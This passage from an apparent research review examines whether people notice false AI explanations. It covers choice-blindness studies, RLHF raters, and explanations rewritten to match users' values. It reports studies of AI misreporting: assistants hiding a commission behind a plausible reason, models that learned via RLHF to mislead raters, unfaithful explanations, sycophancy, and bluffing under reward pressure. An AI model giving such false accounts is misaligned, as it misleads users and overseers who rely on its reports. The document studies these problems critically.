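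By the end, 13 of the 20 participants were convinced that AI can understand human values, though only seven thought it can have them. Just five had preferred the model's chart, so at least eight of the 13 were convinced even though they had judged their own chart to be more accurate. Some may have held this belief before the study began. Seventeen of the 20 also worried about companies using the technology to build profiles of people's values.

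### Why the two experiments came out differently

The scanner study's 80% and the chat study's 25% aren't comparable measures of how easily machines fool people. In the scanner study, participants received a single verdict, and 80% supplied a reason for it. In the chat study, participants saw two charts, and 25% chose the model's over their own. A participant in the chat study could think the model's chart was fairly good and still choose her own, an option the scanner's participants didn't have.

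The claims also differed in how easily people could check them. Day's users could reread their own messages, but nobody could inspect the brain activity behind the scanner's result. The scanner experiment dealt with only one attitude, and people may not have a firm view of how they feel about charity. A chart of 19 values gives people many more chances to spot an error. The model's description also contained real information about the person, so people who accepted parts of it were not necessarily wrong. The two experiments differ in so many ways that comparing them cannot show which difference mattered most.

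Another part of the chat study suggests that alternatives help only to a limited extent. For each of five questions, on topics such as wealth and community, participants rated how much each of four unlabelled answers sounded like them. Another Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had written one answer from the participant's chats, one from the questionnaire scores, one to express the opposite values and one from randomly generated values. The average ratings on personal questions that participants had written themselves were as follows.

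| Basis of the answer | Average rating (1 to 6) |
|---|---|
| The participant's chats | 4.83 |
| The participant's questionnaire scores | 4.62 |
| Random values | 3.70 |
| Opposite values | 2.27 |

People readily recognised values opposed to their own, but were more lenient towards random ones. The random answers scored between 3 ("a little like me") and 5 ("like me") on the questionnaire's scale. Some participants said they had given middling scores because such answers were pleasant and general enough to suit any values. One man gave the top score both to the answer based on his chats and to its supposed opposite, and said the two did not contradict each other. The ratings reflect style as well as values, so a familiar tone could have raised some of them. Even so, they suggest that a false value report is more likely to go unnoticed when it is vague and agreeable than when it contradicts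 the user.

An assistant that gives one reason for a decision leaves the user in much the same position as the scanner's participants, with no other explanation to compare it to. Yun and colleagues recommend adding friction to explanations, for instance by showing reasons for and against a conclusion, the system's uncertainty, and the messages it relied on. They did not test whether this would make people harder to mislead.

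### How well users know their own preferences

Yun and colleagues measured the model's errors against participants' own answers, which were also imperfect. The three items for each value should draw similar ratings from the same person. Their consistency was 0.72 for a typical value, where 1 is perfect, but only 0.29 for tolerance. Participants also made errors by misreading questions and answering cautiously. A difference between the model's answer and a participant's could therefore be the participant's mistake.

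In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026) compared what people said with what they chose. They wrote 16 short scenarios about a project manager who receives an email and must reply. Each email was urgent or not, took much or little effort to answer, came from a more or less important sender, and was routine or new. The scenarios only hinted at these features, for example by mentioning a meeting the next day. Fifty people who regularly handled email at work each saw 15 pairs of scenarios and chose the one in each pair for which they would rather have AI draft the reply. Afterwards they ranked the four features by importance.

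From the 750 choices, the researchers estimated a strength for each scenario. In the model they used, the chance of choosing one scenario over another is the first scenario's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths, so a scenario with a strength of 0.6 would be chosen over one with 0.2 three times out of four. They then checked which features correlated with strength. Effort had a correlation of 0.597, while urgency, which participants had ranked first, had a correlation of about zero.

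Lai and colleagues also tested how much accuracy a designer would lose by relying on users' stated rankings. A rule that gave urgency 40% of the weight and effort 30%, in line with those rankings, predicted 57.7% of choices. Equal weights for all four features predicted 58.9%, and a rule that ignored urgency and gave effort 55% predicted 61.3%. The gain is small, and the last rule had an advantage because its weights came from the choices made in the same study.

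The researchers call the result a "complete preference inversion", which is too strong. On average, participants ranked urgency at 2.06 and effort at 2.18, where 1 is most important, so effort, the true driver, came a close second. Their clearer mistake was to overstate urgency's influence. Lai and colleagues also point out that urgency appeared in 20.3% of the reasons people gave at the time of choosing but in 66% of their later reflections, which they see as a sign that people exaggerated its role in memory. But the later answers each contained nearly three times as many themes, and urgency's share of all themes mentioned rose only from about 20% to 24%.

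The correlation with urgency is also an average across people and scenarios. If urgency made some people want help and others prefer to write the reply themselves, the two effects could cancel out, and both groups would be right to call urgency important. Its effect may have depended on the type of email. Participants wanted help more with urgent routine emails than with urgent unfamiliar ones, though this difference was not statistically significant.

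Lai and colleagues suggest two reasons people would wrongly name urgency. Deadlines are stressful and therefore easy to remember, and "I was short of time" sounds more professional than "I wanted to avoid the effort". They tested neither explanation directly. If the second is right, some participants may have known why they wanted help but preferred not to say, and would be less mistaken than they appear from the rankings.

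The email study's results look much worse for self-knowledge than those of Morris and colleagues, whose participants reported quite accurately how they weighted the attributes of homes. Differences between the tasks may explain much of the gap. Morris and colleagues listed the attributes, whereas the email study left people to pick out urgency and effort from a story about someone else's job, and gave them only 15 choices. Everyday requests to an assistant are probably closer to the email study, because they seldom list the attributes.

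Users may doubt a true explanation and accept a false one that fits what they believe about themselves. Suppose an assistant offers to draft a reply because the email would take a long time to answer, and says so. A user who believes she mainly wants help with urgent messages may think it has misunderstood her. She would have been more likely to agree if the assistant had said it offered because the email was urgent, even though that would have misstated the assistant's reason and perhaps her own preferences.

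## Raters who defended AI answers they had rejected

Developers use human judgements of AI answers in training, so people's reactions to an AI's explanations can also shape what later models write. If raters cannot tell when an explanation is false, training may reward explanations that read well whether or not they are true.

### How approval becomes training

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare two AI answers to the same request and pick the better one. Developers use these choices to train a second program, called a reward model, to predict which answers people will prefer. They then adjust the AI so that it is more likely to give answers the reward model scores highly. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) describes an early version in which a person compared short stretches of a program's behaviour.

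The scores are usually logarithms of strengths like those in the email study. If nine in ten raters prefer answer A to answer B, A is nine times as strong, so its score should be higher by the natural logarithm of 9, or about 2.2.

Developers now get these comparisons from AI judges as well as human raters. Lambert notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the balance between the two in the latest models is unknown.

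### Four swaps among twenty choices

In March 2026, Wu published a choice blindness experiment with people doing this kind of rating. Fifty participants, recruited through a website for paid research, each compared 20 pairs of AI answers from a public training dataset. After ten of the choices, Wu showed them one answer on a new page, under the words "You selected this response as the better one", and asked for a written reason. In four of those ten rounds, the page showed the answer the participant had rejected.

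Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps (9%). In the experiment with photographs of faces, participants objected to 13% of swaps at the time. Wu sorted the written reasons by which answer they described.

| What the participant wrote | Swaps | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Said this was not the answer they had chosen | 18 | 9% |
| Described the answer they had originally chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| Described the rejected answer on the screen | 42 | 21% |
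| Gave praise that could fit either answer | 71 | 35.5% |

Only the 42 reasons in the third row clearly defended a rejected answer. One participant wrote, "It provides a clear list of steps", although only the substituted answer contained one. If the participant believed this reason, it was confabulation.

In 69 cases, however, the reason described the original answer. One participant praised an answer for going into "further details on what Columbus wanted to do", which was true of the answer they had chosen but not of the one on the screen. This participant may have barely looked at the new page and accurately explained their real choice from memory. Others may have noticed the swap and answered the question they thought the page meant to ask. Some participants who had not objected during the task described the swap in a questionnaire afterwards. The 91% therefore counts swaps that participants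 did not report at the time, including some they may have noticed.

Two language models classified each reason and counted a detection only if the participant explicitly said the answer was not the one they had selected. A participant who merely criticised the answer on the screen counted as having missed the swap.

Wu's study is small and has a single author, and its participants had little reason to care which of two unfamiliar texts they had preferred. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that raters often make up a preference on the spot, or have none, especially when a question involves values. Preferences are more likely to be stable when one answer is clearly better. In data from two existing rating projects, removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. Wu's low detection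 rate may reflect weak preferences as much as poor attention.

Ordinary rating also differs from the experiment, mainly because nobody swaps the answers after raters choose. Professional raters also often see both answers throughout and seldom have to write a reason. The experiment shows that a rater's written defence of an answer is weak evidence that the rater preferred it. It does not show that 91% of training labels, or any other particular share, are wrong, because Wu's participants had recorded their real choices before the swap.

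### Fifteen models told they had chosen the other answer

Wu also tested fifteen language models as possible replacements for human raters. Each model compared 200 pairs and explained its choices. Wu then replied as if the model had chosen the other answer: "Great, so you preferred…". Most models corrected the false statement almost every time, but the worst accepted it in 34% of cases.

The models' earlier choice and reasoning were still in the conversation, an advantage the human participants lacked. When Wu removed the reasoning and left only the choice, acceptance of the false statement rose from near zero to over 50% in some models, and the increase was statistically significant in four. Wu concludes that the models had been comparing the false statement with earlier text rather than monitoring their own preferences.

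Shkolnikov also found that a model relied on the written record. When a randomly selected choice became part of the conversation, the model's later preference followed it in about 99% of runs, and its explanations followed it too. Nobody contradicted the record in those tests, but the user did in Wu's experiment, and some models agreed with the user once their own arguments were gone. A model that corrects a false statement about its choice may therefore only be repeating what it wrote, so the correction isn't evidence that it can identify what produced the choice.

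In another condition, Wu correctly stated which answer the model had chosen, but said that the other was much better and that the model should reconsider. The median model gave way 91.4% of the time. Changing one's mind after an objection can be reasonable, so this isn't choice blindness. But Wu's objection contained no argument, so a model that gives way to it is a poor independent judge. For two of the fifteen models, a coding error also mixed the false statement with the pressure. All the models date from around 2025 or earlier, and current ones may behave differently.

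### How swapped labels weaken the reward

To test how wrong labels affect training, Wu reversed the labels on a random share of 160,800 pairs of answers that people had already compared, then trained reward models on the altered data. Wu measured the signal as the average gap between the models' scores for preferred and rejected answers in a separate set of 8,552 pairs with unaltered labels.

Swapping 16.3% of the labels halved this gap in a reward model with 86 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). In a model with 2 billion parameters, it took 32.6%. Accuracy, the usual measure of quality, is the share of pairs in which the preferred answer scores higher. It fell by only 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels swapped, 2.5 with 20% and 4.5 with 30%.

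Randomly swapped labels can shrink the score gap between two answers without lowering accuracy. If 90% of raters prefer answer A to answer B, A's score should be 2.2 higher. Swapping a fifth of the labels at random reduces A's share to 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74%, which corresponds to a gap of only about 1.05. The gap is less than half its original size, but A still scores higher, so the pair still counts as correct.

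The smaller gap matters because the scores determine how strongly training favours one answer over another. Wu tested this by having a model write several answers and keeping the one that the reward model scored highest. With clean labels, this improved quality by 0.335 on an independent scale. With half of the labels swapped, which makes them no better than coin tosses, quality did not improve, although the reward model's scores kept rising when there were more answers to choose from. Those scores tended to be higher for longer answers, so a reward model can favour a superficial feature even when its labels contain no information about quality.

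Both reward models were small, and Wu did not run the full training process. The dataset's raters had agreed with researchers only about 63% of the time, and Wu estimates from this that 10–15% of the labels were already wrong.

Random errors like these could make training worse at rewarding true explanations, but training would favor false explanations over true ones only if raters' errors consistently favored the false ones.

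### When approval rewards the plausible report

Wu did not train an assistant on value reports, so the following is an inference. In the commission example, the assistant booked the slower flight A for a traveller who hates long journeys. Suppose a rater compares two explanations for that booking. In one, the assistant says, "I chose A because you care about price and emissions." In the other, it admits that the traveller's values favoured B and that the commission tipped the choice. The rater sees both explanations but not the decision weights, so approval can depend only on how the explanations read. If raters cannot tell true value reports from false ones, they will reward the more plausible report.

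Training does not always favour the false sentence. The true reason is often also the most plausible, and raters then reward the truth by accident. If raters have no preference between the two sentences, their ratings don't push the model towards either. They might even prefer the admission because it sounds candid. The inference to misreports holds only where raters find the truth less appealing than an available falsehood, which is likely when the real reason is a commission or a bias.

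A slight preference among raters can then have a large effect. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) analysed an idealised version of training. It multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(βr), where r is the answer's score and β is how hard the developers optimise, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Suppose the assistant starts out equally likely to give either explanation of the booking, and 60% of raters prefer the one that omits the commission. The odds of a rater preferring the omission are 60 to 40, or 1.5, so training multiplies the odds of the assistant giving it by 1.5 to the power of β. The assistant then omits the commission 60% of the time at β = 1 and 88% of the time at β = 5.

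Shapira and colleagues tested the mechanism on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users when they are wrong. They wrote prompts in which the user stated a false belief, then used public reward models to score answers that agreed with the user and answers that corrected them. Agreement earned the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. Picking the highest-scoring of several answers increased agreement on those prompts and reduced it on the others. Whether training spreads a falsehood therefore depends on which answer the reward favours in that case.

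They also suggest, but did not test, that the bias would be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt rates the answer, because people may favour answers that share their own mistakes. This would matter for value reports because the user is best placed to say whether a report sounds right, but she may also be wrong about what she values.

### Evidence that training can reward a false account

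In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), people had three minutes to judge each of a model's answers to questions about long passages, which they could consult. They accepted 41.0% of wrong answers before RLHF and 65.1% after it. With a more general reward model, the figure rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. The model barely became more accurate, but it learned to support wrong answers with selective or invented evidence. The models were small and are now old, and the time limit made checking hard. But someone rating a value report has no equivalent of the passage to consult.

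People can also approve of an inaccurate account of their own preferences. Participants in *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (2026) helped build AI agents to represent their views on household energy. Most came to feel that the agents represented them well, but independent checks found only mixed agreement. The agents did best on questions where people held similar views, and a participant who saw only one agent could not have noticed that it tended to answer like the others. Asking raters to value honesty may not be enough either. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), users asked for truthfulness more often than any other quality, yet they sometimes chose the answer with more errors.

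The closest test of the inference concerns explanations that leave out an influence the model was told to avoid. In *Truthful or Fabricated?*, Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025) asked a small Llama model, for example, to fill a gap in a sentence with "his" or "her" without relying on stereotypes about professions. They compared its answers with those it gave when a neutral word such as "person" replaced the profession. When a reward model picked the best of 16 answers, the share of stereotypical choices rose from 56.7% to 72.4%, and the gap from the neutral version grew from 7.6 to 20.9 percentage points. The share of explanations that acknowledged the profession's influence rose only from 23.3% to 30.3%. The reward model could detect when an explanation acknowledged breaking the instruction, but it could not check whether the other explanations were true.

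A second task gave the model algebra problems along with a solution it was not supposed to use. The reward model scored correct answers highly, but gave them lower scores if they mentioned using the solution. Selecting the best of 16 answers raised accuracy from 75.2% to 93.6%, while the rate of mentioning the solution's use fell from 2.7% to 1.7%. This evidence is weaker because the advantage from having the solution shrank from 18.8 to 15.0 points, so some of the gain must have come from picking answers the model could have reached without the solution.

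Training on the reward model's choices also had uneven effects. On the pronoun task, the share of unfaithful explanations rose from 13.7% to 20.8% with one reward model but stayed at about 13% with another. Ferreira and colleagues then gave the reward model more information by adding a sentence to the explanation whenever removing the profession changed the answer. The sentence admitted the profession's influence. With this addition, the share after training was 10.7% instead of 20.8%, though the method helped much less on the algebra task. It also requires developers to know which influence to look for.

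In theory, hiding information from raters causes the same problem. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) analyses an AI agent whose rater sees only a log of its work. If the agent can keep failures out of the log, the rater will overestimate its performance, and training can reward the concealment. Training could similarly reward an assistant for leaving a commission out of its explanation.

One remedy would be to give larger rewards for honest reports that can be checked. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) studied this with automatic rewards instead of human raters. Its models inspected computer programs. Answering "correct" always earned a reward b, because the checker could not verify that answer. Answering "buggy" earned a reward r only if the model supplied an input that made the program fail. If the model finds such an input with probability p, an honest attempt on a faulty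 program earns p × r on average. One model started with p at 0.735, so if r equaled b, it would earn more on average by calling every faulty program correct.

Across their tasks, the model never ended up mostly bluffing in runs where p × r started above b, but it did in runs where p × r started well below b. In one logic task, the researchers could still read the right answer from the model's internal activity after it had stopped giving that answer, so training can remove an honest report without removing the information behind it.

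Raising the reward for honest reports even further caused the opposite error, with two models calling about half of the correct programs buggy when p × r was three times b. Value reports might have the same problem, because an assistant rewarded enough for admitting hidden influences could learn to report influences that played no part in its decision.

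## Explanations rewritten to match the user's own criteria

A company that wants users to like its assistant's explanations can estimate what each user looks for and rewrite the explanations to match, without relying on training. *Do User-Aligned Explanations Steer Human Decisions?* (Yang, Kagawa and Baba, 2026) tested the effect of this rewriting by keeping the AI's advice the same and changing only the reasons shown for it. Of the experiments described so far, this one comes closest to the misreport in which an assistant names a value that the user holds but that did not drive the decision.

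### Mixing the user's criteria with the AI's

The experiment had 167 participants and three prediction tasks. Yang and colleagues chose an objective task (whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year), a high-stakes one (whether a defendant would reoffend within two years) and a subjective one (whether someone would like to go on another date).

Participants first made decisions without AI, and the researchers used those decisions to estimate each person's criteria. The conference slides don't specify the method. The usual method is to find the weights that best reproduce a person's answers, as Morris and colleagues did with choices between homes. If someone predicts a high income for nearly every graduate, and age barely changes their predictions, the estimated weight will be large for education and small for age.

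Each participant then made 50 decisions with the AI's help. She gave an initial answer, saw the AI's prediction with an explanation, and gave a final answer. The prediction was always the AI's own, but the criteria in the explanation came from a formula:

criteria shown = α × user's criteria + (1 − α) × AI's criteria

Japanese slides on the study list five values of α (0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1), each used for ten of the 50 decisions. At α = 0, participants saw the AI's criteria. At α = 1, they saw their own criteria presented as the AI's.

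The flight booking shows how the formula changes a value report. Suppose the assistant's weights are 0.2 for price, 0.2 for travel time and 0.6 for emissions, while the user's own are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. At α = 0.75, the price weight shown to her is 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.5. The last column of the table gives the result of applying the test for a driving value to the weights shown to her.

| α | Price | Time | Emissions | Apparent driving value |
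|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | Emissions |
| 0.25 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | Emissions |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | Neither on its own |
| 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | Price |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | Price |

Flight A wins by 1.4 points in every row, so the displayed weights always support the booking and nothing looks wrong. But emissions drove the decision. The displayed weights no longer show this once α passes one third, and they point to price instead once α passes two thirds. In this example, a small adjustment exaggerates a minor reason, and a large one replaces the main reason with another.

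### Where the rewritten reasons changed decisions

Yang and colleagues compared how often participants' final answers matched the AI's advice at each value of α, using α = 0 as the baseline. Agreement rose significantly at 0.75 and above in both the income and dating tasks, and also at 0.25 in the dating task. The slides do not list 0.5 among the dating results, and it would be odd for a small adjustment to work where a larger one failed, so the result at 0.25 may be partly due to chance. A statistically significant increase is unlikely to be due to chance, but it may still be small.

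In the reoffending task, agreement did not change significantly, perhaps because participants were more cautious when a defendant's future was at stake. They nevertheless reported more trust and satisfaction, particularly at 0.75 and above. Yang and colleagues still see a risk of over-reliance, because people who come to trust an adviser may check its later advice less carefully. The experiment did not follow participants long enough to test this.

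According to the paper's abstract, matching explanations to people's criteria also made participants "more uniformly susceptible". Individual differences therefore seem to have protected people less when each person received reasons chosen to suit them.

Participants who agree with the AI more often are not necessarily judging worse, because its advice may be right. They would then reach a good answer while misunderstanding how the AI reached it. Some of the criteria in these tasks are also beliefs rather than values. Someone who uses education to guess incomes believes it predicts earnings, but need not care about education itself. The dating task comes closest to a value report because people bring their own preferences to it, and a small adjustment may have been enough there.

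Participants did not know about the adjustment until the researchers revealed it at the end. The slides report questions about whether the adjustment was acceptable and whether companies should disclose it, but none about whether participants had noticed it. Agreement increased, so the rewritten reasons did not put people off on average. Some participants may still have found it suspicious that the AI's reasoning was so similar to their own.

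Participants had one clue that an ordinary user might not get. Because α varied over the 50 decisions, the AI's apparent criteria changed too, and an attentive participant could have wondered why the same system emphasized education in one case and hardly mentioned it in another. An assistant that always used the same α would look consistent.

Once they knew about the adjustment, 71.8% of participants objected to its use in high-stakes settings. Participants were more willing to accept it for subjective or low-stakes decisions. For high-stakes settings, 95.2% thought disclosure necessary and 64.7% thought it should be mandatory. Participants wanted disclosure even for tasks where they accepted the practice, so a company could not assume that users who accept it would be content not to know about it.

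### Hiding the factors a system used

Researchers were building explanations around what people want to hear before today's chatbots existed. In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) wrote a program with if-then rules that used race and gender to judge how risky defendants were in bail decisions. They then generated an explanation, also written as if-then rules, that left out both and featured factors people would expect to matter, such as prior jail time and failures to appear in court.

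Experts in law and criminal justice were 9.8 times as likely to trust the program when they saw the misleading explanation as when they saw its real rules. If that figure is a ratio of two percentages, at most about one in ten of those who saw the real rules trusted the program. The experts evidently objected to the use of race and gender when they could see it, but the misleading explanation gave no sign that the program used either.

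Checking the explanation against the program's decisions might not have helped. Lakkaraju and Bastani's method favoured explanations that closely reproduced those decisions, which an explanation can do without mentioning race or gender if other facts about a person are correlated with them. They also proved that an explanation can match every decision and still mislead. Suppose that on every trip a user has taken, the cheaper flight also had lower emissions. If her assistant had looked only at emissions, the explanation "It always picks the cheaper flight" would still fit her whole booking history, and her records would appear to confirm the misreport.

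Li and Yin (2024), in *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, used a model of human behaviour to design misleading explanations. They recorded the decisions people made when shown an AI's prediction and scores for how much each factor had counted towards it. They trained a small neural network to predict those decisions, then adjusted the scores until the network predicted the decision they wanted. The AI's prediction stayed the same, and the altered scores still had to support it.

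In the income task, the researchers tried to make people see men as high earners and women as low earners. In the reoffending task, they tried to turn judgements against black defendants and in favour of white ones. About 310 people across four tasks saw scores altered for purposes like these. In the income and reoffending tasks, and in a third that involved spotting biased text, their errors were significantly more unequal between the two groups than those of people who saw standard explanations. The evidence was weaker in the fourth task, which involved toxic text.

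Caution about reoffending therefore does not protect people from every altered explanation. Li and Yin designed each explanation to produce a particular verdict, whereas Yang and colleagues only moved theirs towards the participant's criteria. The outcomes also differ, since overall agreement with the AI can stay the same while errors shift from one group to another.

Participants rated the altered scores about as transparent, useful and trustworthy as the standard ones. Li and Yin conclude that people generally fail to detect anything abnormal, but their survey did not ask whether anything had seemed wrong. Each participant also saw only one kind of explanation, so the similar ratings show that altered scores looked acceptable to people who had nothing to compare them with. Most users are in the same position when an assistant gives its reasons.

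### Convincing reasons for wrong answers

In two other studies, both the AI's answer and its explanation were false. These studies can show how much a false explanation adds to the effect of a false answer, and when people resist both.

*Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) asked 589 Americans to rate news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). An AI then labelled each headline true or false, and participants could revise their rating. Some participants saw only the label, while others also saw an explanation by GPT-3, now a very old language model. When the label was wrong, the explanation argued for it.

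| Headline | Effect of a wrong label alone | Further effect of a deceptive explanation |
|---|---|---|
| False | Belief rose by 0.71 | Rose by another 0.32 |
| True | Belief fell by 1.72 | Fell by another 0.72 |

The label caused most of the damage, but the explanation increased that damage by over 40% in both cases. Deceptive explanations also changed ratings more than honest ones did, perhaps partly because people had less to learn from an honest explanation. Someone who already rates a true headline at 4 can raise the rating by only one point but can lower it by three.

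In MIT Media Lab's *Deceptive Reasoning by AI Can Amplify Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), participants were harder to persuade that a false headline was true when the explanation did not logically support the label. This suggests that some people noticed the gap in the argument. People who claimed more knowledge of a topic were slightly more likely to believe a false headline after a deceptive explanation. The paper recommends teaching people to recognise invalid reasoning, but that would do little against a value misreport, which can be logical. For example, "You care about price, and this flight is cheaper" is a sound reason to choose flight A even if the assistant chose it for a different reason.

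In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) gave 205 people 40 exam-style questions, each with an AI's answer and explanation. Thirty of the answers were wrong. The researchers had a language model defend the wrong answers in various styles and discarded the least convincing attempts. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 7 and said what it rested on, such as the explanation or their own knowledge.

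| Cases compared | Average trust, wrong answer | Average trust, correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Participant relied on the explanation | 4.53 | 4.59 |
| Participant relied on own knowledge | 4.47 | 5.76 |
| Easy questions | 3.69 | 4.98 |
| Mathematics and logic | 3.95 | 4.98 |
| Biology, medicine and health | 5.10 | 4.76 |
| Business and management | 5.07 | 4.56 |

Fan and colleagues emphasise the top row, where trust was nearly the same for right and wrong answers. That row covers about 65% of cases, but these may not be a fair sample, because a participant who spotted an error would probably say she had relied on her own knowledge, which would put the case in the second row. Across all cases, trust was 0.37 points lower for wrong answers, so people did distinguish them from right ones, but only slightly.

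They did so mainly when they could judge the answer for themselves. On hard questions, they trusted wrong answers slightly more than correct ones. The most persuasive explanations tended to combine a neutral tone with citations, statistics or equations, while those with flattery or emotional language were usually less persuasive. Users may therefore find it easier to doubt a value report that praises their priorities than one that simply lists them as the reasons for a booking.

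The study counted a trust score of 1 to 3 as detecting an attack. This is a looser standard than in the choice blindness experiments, where participants had to indicate that something was wrong. A low score could mean that the participant had found the error, but it could also come from someone who distrusts AI and would have rated a correct answer just as low.

People can also ignore a plausible explanation. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked participants whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest. Some saw "bogus explanations", which sound plausible but do not reflect how the AI reached its prediction. Participants tended to follow their own intuition. People often already have opinions about songs, and a reason that does not appeal to those opinions may have little effect.

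A false explanation built from the user's own criteria is harder for her to resist using what she knows. In Fan and colleagues' study, people's own knowledge helped them because it conflicted with the wrong answers. But a false report that names a value the user holds agrees with what she knows, so her knowledge makes the report more convincing.

### When rewording becomes misreporting

An explanation in the user's terms can also help her understand a system. A full list of the factors in a decision may be long, technical and mostly irrelevant to her. In *Selective Explanations*, Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2023) argue that people normally explain things selectively, and propose that AI systems do the same by showing the parts of a model's reasoning that fit the recipient's preferences. In their experiments, this showed promise in reducing over-reliance on AI and improving decisions, though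 some of the benefit seems to have come from letting people give input rather than from the selection itself.

A selective explanation differs from the formula that Yang and colleagues used because everything in it comes from the model's own reasoning, whereas none of the formula's weights do at α = 1. But selection can also mislead. The assistant that gave emissions a weight of 0.6 also gave price 0.2, so price did count in favour of A. If the assistant mentions only price because the user likes to hear about price, its explanation is true but omits the value that drove the decision.

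A rewritten explanation can be treated as a translation if it changes the words but leaves the user with correct expectations about how the decision could have gone differently. The assistant can replace "emissions" with "the smaller carbon footprint you asked for" without misleading her, provided she did ask for it. She will still correctly expect the assistant to choose another flight if A turns out to be much more polluting.

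A misreport gives her the wrong expectations about when the assistant would switch from A to B. With its real weights, it would keep booking A until A's price score fell by 7 points, from 8 to 1. If it showed her a price weight of 0.6, she would expect it to switch after a fall of about 2.3 points. She might leave it to watch fares, confident that it would react to a moderate increase, and pay far more than she meant to.

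By this standard, an explanation can be a misreport and still be useful. Li and Yin also altered explanations for a benign purpose, to steer people towards the AI's advice when it was probably right and away from it when it was probably wrong. People's decisions became significantly more accurate in three of the four tasks, even though the explanations misrepresented what the AI had relied on. That trade may be worthwhile, but a user who wants to know if she can delegate her next decision needs a true explanation.

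A disclosure label such as "we adapted these reasons to your priorities" would warn the user not to read the reasons as the assistant's own, but she still would not know what its own reasons were. This is why Yang and colleagues call for verification as well.

Another option is to change the decision-maker instead of the explanation. *EXAGREE* (2024) distinguishes an explanation's faithfulness from its plausibility, which is its agreement with what people already believe. Several models often perform about equally well while relying on different factors, so the paper proposes searching among them for one whose actual reasons match what the user considers important. An explanation of that model can then be both faithful and plausible.

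In the flight example, the assistant could replace its weights with the user's. It would still book A by 1.4 points, and the explanation "because you care about price" would then be true. For a user who hates long journeys, using her weights would change the booking to B, the flight she would want. A company that knows a user's criteria well enough to cite them in an explanation could often use them in the decision too. It has a reason not to when it benefits from the original choice, for example because it earns a commission on flight A.

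## The same advice given for different values

A user who asks an AI about a personal dilemma may accept its recommendation but reject its reason, or the reverse. The experiments on rewritten explanations kept the AI's answer fixed, so they could not show whether the recommendation or the reason matters more to the user. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) varied both in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*. They call it decision alignment when an AI recommends the option that the user's values favour, and reason alignment when its stated reasons appeal to the value the user ranks higher.

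### Three advisors for each dilemma

The paper illustrates the design with a parent who asks whether to take a promotion or keep more time for her children. Suppose a questionnaire shows that she cares more about the people close to her than about success. A reply can recommend either option and cite either value as the reason, so there are four possible replies.

| Recommendation | Reason | Type of advisor |
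|---|---|---|
| Keep the family time | Being present is how you care for your children | Fully aligned |
| Keep the family time | Saying no now leaves you free for a bigger offer | Decision-aligned |
| Take the promotion | The extra money will help you care for them | Reason-aligned |
| Take the promotion | It would advance your career | Not used |

The promotion dilemma is an illustration, and the experiment used eight others. Its 121 participants, from the US and the UK, never saw a reply of the fourth type.

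Participants first completed a 21-item version of Schwartz's values questionnaire. The chatbot study used a longer version for its baseline. Schwartz arranges values in a circle, with compatible values side by side and conflicting ones opposite each other. Benevolence (caring for people close to you) and universalism (fairness to everyone) lie opposite achievement and power. Self-direction and stimulation lie opposite security, conformity and tradition. All eight dilemmas involved opposite values, so that each value clearly favoured a different option. This excluded most everyday dilemmas. GPT-5.5 sorted 200 of them from an existing collection and found opposite values in only 57. Many of the others involved values closer together on the circle, such as benevolence and security.

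In one of the eight, the user's best friend, Maya, is having a birthday party just before the user gives an important presentation at work. For a participant who scored higher on benevolence than on achievement, going to the party counted as the decision her values favoured. The fully aligned advisor told her to go because Maya needed her there. The decision-aligned advisor also told her to go, but its reason was that handling demanding commitments with composure builds a strong reputation. The reason-aligned advisor told her to stay at home because she was too worn out to be good company and could give Maya proper attention later.

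Participants knew the advisors only by colour, and each advisor kept its type throughout. After reading the three replies to a dilemma, participants chose the advisor they would want to ask if they faced a similar decision.

### Why the opposite advice won

The reason-aligned advisor received 40% of the choices, compared with 31% for the fully aligned one and 29% for the decision-aligned one. Its lead over each was statistically significant. Park and colleagues suggest that people may want an advisor to offer an alternative, provided it starts from something they care about.

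However, the same percentages could have come from people who ignored the reasons. Only the reason-aligned advisor recommended the option that the participant's values did not favour, while the other two split the participants who wanted the favoured option. Suppose participants looked only at the recommendation, and in 40% of cases preferred the option that their questionnaire answers did not favour. The reason-aligned advisor would then get 40% and the others about 30% each, almost exactly the observed percentages. The missing fourth reply would have helped to distinguish the two explanations, because it would have recommended the same option as the reason-aligned advisor but cited the other value.

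Participants may well have often preferred the option their questionnaire scores counted against. The researchers inferred the favoured decision from those scores and did not ask participants what they would do. In another dilemma, a pianist's friend expects her to play at a fundraiser for free, though the friend pays other performers. Someone can value benevolence above achievement and still want to charge a fee.

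The reason-aligned advisor recommended the fee, arguing that honesty about money would protect the friendship. Such advice gives people an unselfish reason to do what benefits them. Of the 121 participants, 107 put concern for others above personal success and power, so in half of the dilemmas the reason-aligned advisor usually gave them unselfish reasons for the more self-interested choice. Its lead appeared to be larger in those dilemmas. If the unselfish reasons were part of its appeal, an assistant could gain by inventing them, but this design cannot show that they were.

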